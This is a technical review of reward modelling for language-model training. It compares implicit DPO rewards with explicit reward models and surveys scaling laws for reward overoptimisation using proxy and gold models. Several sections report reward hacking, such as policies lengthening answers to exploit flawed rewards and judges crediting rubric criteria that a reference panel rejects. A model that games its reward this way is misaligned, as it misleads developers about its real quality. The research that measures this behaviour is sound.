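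In longer answers, the change in reward is a sum over pairs of positions, one in the new answer and one in a training answer. Each term multiplies the similarity of the hidden states before the two tokens by a coefficient. For a token $v$ in the new answer and a token $w$ in the training answer, with preceding texts $c_v$ and $c_w$, the coefficient is

$$\rho=\mathbf{1}[v=w]-\pi(v\mid c_w)-\pi(w\mid c_v)+\sum_t \pi(t\mid c_v)\,\pi(t\mid c_w)$$

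The first term is 1 if the tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. When they differ, $\rho$ is likely to be negative if each token would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do. In the example, $\rho$ is −0.36 for "certainly" against "yes" and −0.06 for "certainly" against "no". The terms for the loser have the opposite sign, so the total is −0.3. With longer answers, the texts before the tokens also differ, and a paraphrase of the winner can then lose reward while a paraphrase of the loser gains it.

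Razin and colleagues proved a theorem about the one-word case. If answers are one token long and the hidden states stay fixed, an implicit reward model's accuracy on pairs of unseen answers remains at exactly 50% throughout training, however informative the hidden states are. An explicit model trained for long enough will correctly order at least the unseen pairs that are ordered correctly by the separator with the widest margin between winners and losers in the training data.

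They also ran a test with short sentences in which training changed all the parameters. The winning answers expressed agreement, as in "A truthful reply is yes", and the losing ones disagreement, as in "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward model ranked these sentences perfectly, even for new prompts. On paraphrases such as "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope", the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only 2% of the time, which means they almost always scored disagreement above agreement. This is an extreme case, with only eight different training sentences, but it shows that the effect doesn't depend on fixed hidden states.

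A generative reward model reads the answer as part of its input and gives its reward through the token "Yes". The analysis therefore also implies that the answer's wording should affect the reward mainly through the hidden states, as it does in an explicit model with a linear head. Consistent with this, generative models scored 91.8% on RewardBench mathematics after maths training, against 51.5% for the implicit models.

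Two other differences between implicit and explicit reward models might have explained the gap. An implicit reward uses the hidden states at every position in the answer, not only the last, and subtracts the log-probability under the reference model. The gap remained when Razin and colleagues trained explicit models on the average of all the hidden states, and implicit models without a reference model.

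### The generation–verification explanation

A rival explanation is that an implicit reward model, which is also a policy, has to learn to write answers as well as judge them. Writing a good answer is often harder than recognising one, just as solving a sudoku is harder than checking a finished grid. Learning both tasks from the same comparisons might therefore make the model judge answers less accurately than one that only learns to judge.

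Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) develop this idea furthest in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They prove that, under idealised conditions, training a reward model and then optimising a policy against it gives the same policy as DPO, provided that the reward models and the policies can express the same set of rewards. They then ask why a separate reward model still helps in practice, even though it learns from the same comparisons and so can't add information.

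They demonstrated this with Pythia models of 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters, using about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained both a DPO policy and an explicit reward model on these comparisons. The policy then generated 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst formed a new pair for another round of DPO. GPT-4o, used as the judge, preferred the new policy's summaries more often than the first policy's, even though the second round used no new human judgements.

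Their explanation has three steps. First, for a task like summarisation, the rule for recognising good answers is simpler than the rule for writing them. Second, neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, so a limited set of comparisons is enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Third, optimising a policy against that reward model limits the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, whereas DPO searches among all policies.

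The explanation relies on the difference between scoring a finished answer and choosing the next token, so it applies even when the reward model is as large as the policy. To choose well, a policy has to consider all the ways the answer could continue. Its token probabilities therefore amount to a Q-function, the reinforcement-learning term for a function that values each possible next step by what can follow it. According to Swamy and colleagues, DPO has to learn this more complicated function even when the trained model is used only to rank answers.

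The measurements of reward models fit this account. On held-out comparisons, the explicit models had the best likelihood. Models that scored an answer by its summed log-probability did worse, and DPO models, which also subtract the reference model's log-probability, did worse still. As n grew, best-of-n sampling produced the same order.

They also looked for tasks where a separate reward model should have no advantage. In the first, the models wrote two-word summaries, which leave little to plan. In the second, the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a particular human summary. Computing that score requires the human summary, and a model that had it could simply output it. The extra round of DPO raised the win rate by at most about one point in the first task and brought no improvement in the second. On ordinary summaries, online DPO was 10 to 12 points ahead of offline DPO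 at every amount of training data they tried.

### Judging without being able to generate

Razin and colleagues accept that this may explain why the policies differ, but they deny that it explains why implicit reward models rank answers less accurately. Their first argument is a theorem. Suppose a reward model has to score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one. Take the reference model, multiply the probability of each correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, and divide all the probabilities by their new sum, $Z(x)$. The implicit rewards of the resulting policy are

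$$r(x,y)=\begin{cases}\delta-\beta\log Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is correct}\\ -\beta\log Z(x) & \text{if } y \text{ is incorrect}\end{cases}$$

The gap is exactly $\delta$, so the policy is a perfect judge. Since $Z(x)$ is greater than 1, the policy's chance of writing a correct answer rises by less than a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\delta=0.3$, that factor is about 20. If the reference model wrote a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new policy would do so about once in 50 million.

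The theorem is weaker when the margin is large compared with $\beta$. With the same margin and $\beta=0.01$, the value in Razin's experiments, the factor is about $10^{13}$. The policy in this example would write almost only correct answers if it scored every correct answer above every incorrect one by that margin. Real training sets compare each correct answer with only a few incorrect ones, so a trained policy can fit its data and still put most of its probability on texts that appear in no comparison.

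The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment described earlier tests this case. Finding such a cycle in a large graph is hard, but checking a proposed one is easy, so an implicit reward model should do badly if its accuracy depends on being able to generate a cycle. Razin and colleagues trained implicit and explicit models from the same 1B Pythia model on the same 1,000 ten-vertex graphs. The implicit models ordered 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models. When used as policies, the implicit models made one attempt at each of the 1,200 training and test graphs and found no Hamiltonian cycles.

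That last result shows that nearly perfect judging didn't require useful generation. It doesn't show that the policies had learned nothing about generating cycles. In a ten-point graph with a single Hamiltonian cycle, only about one in 180,000 orderings of the points is correct, so a policy could have become 20 times better than random ordering and would still most likely have produced no correct answers. The result also fits the account based on tokens, because every answer in this task consists of the same ten labels, with no unfamiliar wording to cause trouble.

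Swamy's two-word summaries fit the token account less well. If wording alone explained the advantage of an explicit reward model, that advantage should persist with short answers, since Razin's theorem about unseen tokens concerns one-token answers. However, Swamy's experiment measured policy quality, not how accurately the reward models ranked summaries. Also, with tens of thousands of training posts, few words in the test summaries would have been new.

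For static accuracy, the token account is better supported, because it predicted the failures on reworded answers and the Hamiltonian result is direct evidence against the generation–verification explanation. That explanation remains a plausible one for why a separate reward model leads to better policies. Another reason may be that Razin's explicit models had larger score gaps between answers, relative to the overall spread of their scores. Earlier theoretical work by the same group showed that small gaps slow down reinforcement learning.

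### From 1B to 8B and beyond

Whether implicit or explicit reward models were more accurate depended far more on the test than on model size. After chat training, Razin's explicit models were more accurate on both the original and the paraphrased UltraFeedback answers, with all six starting models, from 1B to 8B, and all three random seeds. On code, the implicit models won 72% of the comparisons and the rest were ties within one point, so larger size did not reverse the ranking there either. In Swamy's experiments, online DPO with an explicit reward model also beat offline DPO across model sizes.

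There is weak evidence that the gap narrows as models grow. In Lin's experiments, the explicit model's average lead on unfamiliar datasets was 3.7 points for Gemma 2B and 1.4 points for Gemma 7B, and it shrank for each of the three training sets. Both kinds improved with size, the implicit models by 5.8 points and the explicit ones by 3.6. This might mean that a small network lacks the capacity to represent the right policy, which is one form of mis-specification. But the lead was 3.2 points for Mistral 7B, so switching model families at 7B changed the lead almost as much as more than tripling the size of Gemma. Size also mattered more than the kind of reward model, since the implicit model built on Gemma 7B was about 2 points more accurate on unfamiliar data than the explicit model built on Gemma 2B.

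Swamy and colleagues varied the size of the explicit reward model separately from the size of the policy. In best-of-n sampling, a reward model much smaller than the policy did almost as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did not do visibly better. They take this as evidence that judging summaries is easy. The result also suggests that the size of an explicit reward model matters less for short summaries than for the harder benchmark questions, where larger models gained so much. Small gains could have gone unnoticed, though, because a win rate measured on 600 prompts has a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

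These matched comparisons stop at 8B. For larger models, the usual source is RewardBench, whose leaderboard ranks DPO models alongside explicit reward models trained as classifiers. Swamy and colleagues note that explicit models also tend to rank at the top there. But as Lin and colleagues point out, such benchmarks don't control for training data, so a large explicit model may outrank a large DPO model because it was trained on better preference data.

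In Lin's RewardBench results with Gemma 2B as the starting model, the type of reward model that scored higher depended on the training data. The explicit model scored 69.4 and the implicit one 63.8 after training on UltraFeedback, and 68.5 and 61.6 after training on HH-RLHF. After training on Chatbot Arena votes, the implicit model scored higher, at 60.1 to 56.3.

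## Overoptimisation and size, measured with a model standing in for human judges

Static accuracy doesn't show how hard a developer can optimise a policy against a reward model before the policy's answers start getting worse. Measuring this with human judges is expensive, because they would have to rate fresh answers at many points in training, and detecting small differences takes many ratings. Researchers therefore often replace the judges with a large gold reward model. It labels pairs of answers, smaller proxy reward models learn from these labels, and a policy learns from one of the proxies. The gold model also scores the policy's answers throughout training, which shows where overoptimisation begins.

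Gao and colleagues introduced this design at OpenAI in 2022. Their gold model was the 6B reward model from InstructGPT, and their proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They also trained two smaller proxies, which they left out because they barely beat chance. A 1.2B policy trained on example answers wrote pairs of answers. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better, and the researchers held out a tenth for validation. These labels contain no noise, so a proxy's errors must come from the limited data or from the proxy itself.

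Gao's team then optimised the policy against each proxy, using best-of-n sampling in some experiments and PPO in others. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. The team shifted and scaled the scores so that the starting policy's answers score 0 on average and one unit of gold reward is one standard deviation of the gold scores.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) recreated the experiment with openly available models, using proxies of 7M, 44M and 1.3B parameters, a 1.4B policy and a 7B gold model. It also added a second set of labels with 25% noise to bring the simulation closer to human labelling.

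### Two laws for the gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence of the optimised policy from the starting policy. For small changes to a policy, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves more like a distance. Two formulas fitted the curves, one for best-of-n sampling and one for reinforcement learning:

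$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)$$

The coefficients are constants fitted to the measurements. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes how much the gold reward gains from optimisation at first, and $\beta$ describes how quickly further optimisation reduces that gain. These two betas are unrelated to the $\beta$ that sets the strength of the penalty on drift in PPO and DPO.

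Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 draws ($d\approx2.4$), and it then successfully predicted the gold reward up to 60,000 draws ($d\approx3.2$). For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the early part of each curve and check the fit against a later part that they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula also can't be right very close to $d=0$, where its slope is infinite.

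The best-of-n curve is a parabola with its peak at $d=\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where the derivative of the gold reward is zero:

$$\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}/\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}-1}$$

Putting $d^*$ back into the formula gives a peak gold reward of $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d^*$. The following numbers use invented coefficients, with $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}=1$ in both columns:

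| Invented example | $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}=0.5$ | $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}=0.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ at the peak | 2.7 | 4.5 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 7.4 | 20.1 |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.36 | 1.79 |
| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | 7.4 | 12.2 |

Because the ratio of the coefficients is in an exponent, cutting $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ by a fifth moves the peak 65% further out and makes it 32% higher.

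KL distances aren't comparable between the two methods, since reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward. Adding a KL penalty didn't raise the gold reward at any given distance and only kept the policy from drifting further, much as ending training early would. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

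### What a larger reward model changes

With reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fitted every proxy from 3M to 3B parameters, while $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$ fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Moving to a larger proxy is therefore like moving from the left column of the table to the right one. With best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with size, and $\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}$ also fell.

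If $\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is constant, the law gives the same gold reward for a 3M proxy as for a 3B one at $d=1$, where the logarithm is zero. If the fit holds that close to the start of training, a larger reward model doesn't help a developer who trains only briefly, but its advantage grows as training continues.

Gao and colleagues interpret the coefficients in terms of two ways a proxy can fail. One is ordinary noise, which they link to $\alpha$. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward plus independent random noise, and the gold reward and the noise follow bell curves with the same variance. An answer that the proxy scores 2 points above average then has a gold reward only 1 point above average, on average, because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for lucky noise. But the expected gold reward still rises with the proxy reward, so such noise can't explain why the gold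 reward eventually falls.

The other failure occurs when the policy's answers stop resembling the proxy's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the proxy may learn that length is good, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops improving them. Gao and colleagues attribute $\beta$ mainly to this failure, and they interpret their results as showing that larger reward models are more robust to unfamiliar answers. That agrees with the results on static accuracy, where size helped most on pairs whose style favoured the worse answer.

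More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were close to chance. Above it, larger proxies improved faster, though they didn't need noticeably fewer comparisons before they began to improve. That last finding contradicted other results inside OpenAI, so it may be specific to this set-up. The comparisons also had to be new, since four passes through 2,000 comparisons did no better than one.

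Gao and colleagues suspected that how well a proxy withstands optimisation depends only on its loss on held-out comparisons. A small proxy trained on a lot of data would then do as well as a large proxy trained on less, provided that their losses were equal. They found weak evidence for this. If it were true in general, adding parameters would be just one way to lower the loss.

### Larger policies

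Gao and colleagues found almost no sign that a larger policy exploits a reward model's flaws faster. They compared policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters, first with a 12M proxy reward model and then with a 3B one. The 6B policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation, but its gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. It also drifted less from its starting point in the same number of training steps.

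One explanation Gao and colleagues consider is that this kind of training mostly reweights answers the starting policy could already write. A larger policy would then have better answers to choose from, but training wouldn't put any more pressure on the reward model. Two policy sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also caution that their laws may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a reward model, which they thought their own models couldn't do.

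*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the comparison to policies of 7B, 14B and 32B parameters. The reward came from GPT-4o mini, a fairly weak judge, which checked answers to medical prompts against a list of criteria. A reference panel re-marked the answers. All three policies ended with similar scores from the weak judge, but the larger ones scored higher with the panel. During training, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that the weak judge had newly credited, and this share grew at a comparable rate for all three sizes. This agrees with Gao's result that larger policies are better without being much more or less prone to exploit the reward, though it isn't a replication because the judge was a general language model with a checklist.

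### DPO and related losses

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafael Rafailov and colleagues, shows that overoptimisation occurs in DPO even though there is no separate proxy to exploit. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They tested DPO and two variants that replace its logistic loss. IPO penalises the squared difference between the implicit-reward margin and a fixed target, and SLiC stops pushing a pair apart once its margin is large enough. For each loss and model size, they tried seven values of the KL coefficient and used GPT-4 to judge how often the models' summaries beat the human-written ones.

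Win rates rose with KL divergence and then fell, as Gao's gold rewards had. When the KL coefficient was small, which lets the policy drift far, the best checkpoint often came after training on only a quarter of the data. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a parabola in KL. A parabola in $d$, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as Gao's formula, so the results support a rise and fall in $d$ but don't favour either law. Each win rate comes from only 256 prompts, so its standard error is about 3 percentage points.

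Model size strongly affected overoptimisation. With the same KL coefficients, the 1B model drifted much further than the larger models, had lower win rates, and began to overoptimise almost immediately. The 6.9B model was less prone to overoptimisation and showed little or none with IPO. The same rise and fall appeared in a 2B Gemma model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, so the pattern isn't limited to Pythia or to summarisation.

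These results are harder to interpret than Gao's because a larger DPO model is both a larger policy and a larger implicit reward model. Gao's experiments, which varied the two separately, suggest that the improvement in robustness comes from the larger reward model, since enlarging only the policy barely moved the peak. But those experiments used a different kind of training, so the inference may not hold for DPO.

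Rafailov's team also measured how strongly the implicit reward depended on length. They sampled answers from each trained model, fitted a straight line to the log-probability ratio against the number of tokens, and recorded the share of the variation that length explained. This share was much higher for the 1B model than for the two larger ones, and it was higher at every size when the KL coefficient kept the policy close to the reference model. The team suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to change, relies on simple features. Some correlation with length is automatic because the ratio is a sum over tokens, but that is true at every size and so doesn't explain the difference between sizes.

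Correcting for length during training changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence but didn't remove overoptimisation, and may have made it worse.

The team argues that overoptimisation happens without a proxy because the comparisons leave most of the policy undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, the reference model gives them equal probability, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The DPO loss is then lowest whenever A and B are equally likely. A policy that gives each of them 50% achieves this, and so does one that gives each of them 1% and puts the other 98% on C, which appears in neither comparison.

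This also helps explain why the usual training statistics were uninformative. With DPO and SLiC, the static accuracy of the implicit reward had little or no correlation with the win rate. With IPO, the correlation was weakly positive, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among models of the same size, those with more accurate implicit rewards did not have higher win rates.

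### Repeated rounds of training

Developers often repeat the whole process. They collect comparisons on the current policy's answers, train a new reward model, and optimise again, so that the reward model has always seen answers like those it has to judge. Gao's law gives a prediction for this. If a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, if the coefficients stay the same, and if the distances add up, the final gold reward is

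$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}}-\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\log d)+\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\,d\log k$$

The last term, the benefit of the extra rounds, is proportional to $\beta_{\mathrm{RL}}$, so it should be greatest for small reward models. With the invented coefficients from the table, one long run to $d=8$ ends at −0.32 for the smaller reward model and 1.35 for the larger one. Four rounds of distance 2 end at 5.23 and 5.78, so the larger model's lead shrinks from about 1.7 to about 0.6.

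Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF with reward models of 70M and 160M parameters, a 410M policy and a 7B gold model. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts twice, and the gold model labelled the pairs. They ran most configurations with eight random seeds.

Overoptimisation shrank from round to round. After the first round, policies with a KL divergence above about 200 had negative gold scores, meaning heavy damage. By the fourth round, gold scores stayed positive at such KL divergences, as long as each round restarted from the original policy. But the improvement levelled off after about three rounds, and a little overoptimisation remained whatever the researchers tried. The averages also showed only part of the remaining mismatch. In every round, the full distributions of proxy and gold rewards moved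 apart again at high KL divergence.

The best method was to train each new reward model on all the comparisons so far and restart the policy from its original state. Continuing from the latest policy, which is closer to what Gao's formula describes, worked worst, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. This doesn't quite refute the formula, which assumes that splitting the distance keeps each round short, because each of Wolf's rounds ran for 6,000 steps, long enough to overoptimise. The experiment does show that a policy damaged in one round may not recover in the next, even with a better reward model.

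The 160M reward model did better than the 70M one with every method. The difference was largest when the policy optimised the average, or the minimum, of the reward models from all the rounds so far. With 70M models, these combinations did much worse than retraining on all the data, but with 160M models they nearly matched it by the fourth round. Interpolating between the latest policy and its starting point also worked better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that the larger model's milder overoptimisation left policies that were easier to repair. Both reward models are tiny by current standards, and one is only a little over twice the size of the other, so extrapolating far from these results would be risky.

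### A law for the amount of data

Gao and colleagues found that their coefficients varied less tidily with the amount of data than with the size of the reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, in its September 2026 version, proposes a law for the data. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

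The argument treats optimisation as picking one answer from many. If the gold rewards of the possible answers are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ random answers is about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above average when $N$ is large. A policy with a KL divergence of $K$ can be about as selective as picking the best of $e^K$ answers, which limits the gain to $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The data also limit the gain, because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about any others. No method can therefore do better than picking the best of those $2M$, and the lower of the two limits applies. (The full version multiplies $M$ by the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt.)

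Gao's formulas describe both the rise and the decline, but their coefficients must be fitted for each reward model. The new law predicts how high the peak can be for a given amount of data, and implies that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. It levels off where Gao's curves turn down, so it doesn't predict how much damage further optimisation does. The limit on the peak also rises very slowly with more data. Ignoring constants, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

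To test it, the researchers used a 70B gold model and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on up to 300,000 comparisons. They optimised against the proxies in two ways, by best-of-n sampling and by reweighting a fixed pool of answers by proxy score. The reweighting approximates the ideal result of KL-penalised training. With noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, a straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward at 0.6B, 98.9% at 1.7B and 97.2% at 4B. Growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt M$ fitted far worse.

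The square root is less certain than the logarithm. At 0.6B, a line in plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and it did slightly better than the square root when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels. The two forms were statistically distinguishable only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so larger training sets also covered more prompts, and the smallest covered just two. Some of the benefit credited to more comparisons may therefore come from more prompts.

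Parameter count doesn't appear in the new law. The ceiling holds for any reward model, however large, so within this theory a bigger proxy can only bring the policy closer to it. But the theory gets this result by assuming that a comparison gives no information about answers outside it. Real reward models do generalise to new answers, and larger ones usually generalise better, as their static accuracy shows. The experiment tested whether the same shape fits at each size, and a good fit at 4B doesn't mean that the 4B proxy reached a higher peak. The result is best read as a law about data that seems to hold across a sevenfold range of sizes. It doesn't overturn Gao's finding that larger reward models withstand more optimisation. It hasn't been tested on policies changed by training, because both methods only select among answers from a fixed reference model.

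### Gold models and people

A gold model's judgments can differ from a person's. Gao and colleagues print the answers that best-of-n sampling chose for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a 12M proxy picked "A sponge", the standard solution, which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws it picked an answer about tornadoes, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 it picked a long-winded answer about potholes, which scored 0.55. The experiment counts that as an improvement on the sponge, though most people would probably disagree.

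Gao and colleagues regard the use of a simulated judge as the main limitation of their work. Optimisation can go wrong because the proxy differs from the labels, or because the labels differ from what people want, for instance when labellers reward an answer that merely looks right. A simulated judge captures only the first difference, so an amount of optimisation that is safe in simulation could be too much in real training.

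The results also depend on how the simulated judge labels responses. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) compared labels from three sources: people, simulated annotators designed to be as inconsistent as people, and GPT-4 with a plain prompt. With the first two, win rates rose and then fell as optimisation continued. They didn't fall with plain GPT-4 labels, which would have led a developer to train for much too long. Overoptimisation also occurred with Gao's perfectly consistent labels, so inconsistency can't be the only cause, but a simulation with unrealistically consistent labels may misplace the peak.

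Shared architecture may also distort the measured effect of size. Gao's gold model and proxies were all GPT-3 models with a score head, so they may have made some of the same errors, and shared errors don't show up as overoptimisation. As a proxy of the same design approaches the gold model's 6B parameters, it also becomes more capable of copying that model exactly. A larger proxy isn't guaranteed to become capable of copying human preferences in the same way, so the benefit of size at the upper end of Gao's range could partly be an artefact. The 2026 experiments are better in this respect because they use a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, with at least a 17-fold difference in size.

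Using the same gold model to choose checkpoints and to score them causes a further bias. Raychev and colleagues did this with their 32B gold model when they selected the best checkpoint of each run in experiments with generative reward models. This tends to inflate the peak scores, because a checkpoint can be chosen partly because the gold model happened to overrate it.

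## Training runs with larger reward models, scored on public benchmarks

Researchers can also test the effect of reward model size without a gold model. They keep the initial policy and training recipe fixed, swap in a larger reward model, and compare the trained policies on public benchmarks of mathematics, code or chat. These experiments are rare because every comparison requires a full training run, but they cover reward models of up to 72B parameters, while Gao's largest proxy had 3B.

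### Two studies from 2024

Ivison, Wang and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, a Llama 2 model that already followed instructions, in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). They built 13B and 70B reward models from the same series and trained each size on two datasets. One was UltraFeedback, with about 61,000 comparisons, and the other added five more sources to it, including StackExchange votes and step-by-step maths labels. They tested every reward model on RewardBench, then in best-of-16 sampling, and finally as the reward for PPO on UltraFeedback prompts.

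| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems, on which the policy scored 46.0 before PPO. Its overall average at that point was 56.8.

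The 70B reward models were best at picking one answer out of 16. A 13B model had the top RewardBench score, but the policy trained with it had the lowest average. With UltraFeedback as the training data, moving from a 13B to a 70B reward model added 4.2 points in best-of-16 sampling but only 0.6 points after PPO. The two averages cover different benchmarks, because the best-of-16 test left out those that don't need long answers. The PPO average gives equal weight to six categories, some of which preference training hardly affects. GSM8K makes up half of one category, so its 5-point gain accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.6 points. The larger reward model may still help PPO less than it helps best-of-16 sampling, because best-of-16 uses only the order of the scores, whereas PPO also depends on how widely they vary.

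The choice of prompts also mattered, even with a large reward model. When Ivison and colleagues ran PPO on prompts from GSM8K's training set, both 70B reward models produced large gains on GSM8K, and the best policy reached 62%. The 13B reward model trained on UltraFeedback did worse with any prompts other than UltraFeedback's. In a second set of runs, which used a Llama 3 8B policy, replacing an 8B reward model with the 70B one raised the overall average from 64.9 to 65.8 and the reasoning score from 57.0 to 60.8. But when the team added extra maths and code prompts to the 70B run, the reasoning score fell to 40.6.

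In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared 9B and 32B reward models by using each to train a 9B policy, GLM4-9B. About 40% of their data was open-ended chat, and the rest was mathematics and code. The reward models learned from comparisons on chat and from correct/incorrect labels on the other tasks. The team trained the policy with PPO and with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops PPO's value model and scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt.

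The table gives the mean score on four reasoning benchmarks (two in mathematics, one in science and one in programming) and the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Before training, the policy had a mean reasoning score of 45.6 and an MMLU score of 71.4.

| Algorithm and answers per prompt | Reasoning, 9B reward model | Reasoning, 32B reward model | MMLU, 9B | MMLU, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
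| PPO, 4 | 47.6 | 49.2 | 71.0 | 70.4 |
| GRPO, 4 | 47.4 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| PPO, 16 | 48.5 | 49.6 | 71.1 | 69.4 |
| GRPO, 16 | 48.3 | 49.5 | 72.2 | 71.4 |

The 32B reward model raised reasoning scores by 1.1 to 1.7 points over the 9B model in all four settings. Its advantage was smaller with 16 answers per prompt than with four. With the 9B model, sampling 16 answers instead of four gave more than half the improvement that switching to the 32B model did. Reward model size had no consistent effect on MMLU scores.

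The result reversed on AlignBench, a Chinese benchmark of how well answers suit users. Hou and colleagues removed its maths and reasoning questions to isolate general preferences, and the policy trained with the 9B reward model did clearly better on the remaining questions than the one trained with the larger reward model. They suggest that larger reward models may overfit the noise in preference data, but they did not test this.

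### A 72B reward model and the length of answers

In Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained reward models of 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B on 82,000 comparisons. Some of these pairs set a good answer from a weaker model against an off-topic answer from a stronger one, which makes it harder for a reward model to succeed by recognising the stronger model's writing. RewardBench scores rose with size, from 92.0 at 7B to 93.2 at 14B, 93.6 at 32B and 95.2 at 72B. Starting from the 72B WorldPM model helped early in training but led to a slightly lower final score.

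The team then used each reward model to train AceReason-Nemotron-1.0-7B, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They used GRPO without a KL penalty, and the reward model scored only the final answer.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used Arena Hard as their main chat benchmark. In it, GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 500 user prompts with those of a baseline, and style control corrects the result for differences such as length and formatting. The policy trained with the 72B reward model had the best style-controlled score. The score of the policy trained with the 7B reward model depended heavily on whether the correction was applied, possibly because that policy raised its reward during training by writing longer answers. Answer length stayed much steadier under the 72B model. Wang and colleagues interpret the growth in length as reward hacking, meaning that the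 policy exploited a flaw in the reward instead of improving. The policy apparently still gained from length on Arena Hard, even though the judge is supposed to value concise answers.

In some early runs with the 7B reward model, the two scores were far apart. To stop training from collapsing in these runs, the team added a KL penalty, averaged the loss within each answer before averaging across answers so that long answers no longer counted for more, and squeezed the rewards into the range from −1 to 1.

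| Runs with the 7B reward model | Best training step | Arena Hard | Arena Hard, style-controlled | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| and loss averaged within answers | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
| and bounded rewards | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

From the second row to the third, the ordinary score rose by 2.1 points, but the style-controlled score fell by 0.8 points and the score on AIME25, a mathematics competition, fell by 2. A developer who looked only at the ordinary score would have concluded that the additional 400 steps had improved the policy.

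Some of the 7B reward model's disadvantage in these runs may come from the training recipe. The shared recipe has no KL penalty and no bounded rewards, which suits the 72B model, but the 7B model needed both for long stable training. Still, not needing these measures is a real advantage of the larger model for developers. Ivison and colleagues similarly observed that their 70B reward model worked well with weaker KL penalties than their 13B one.

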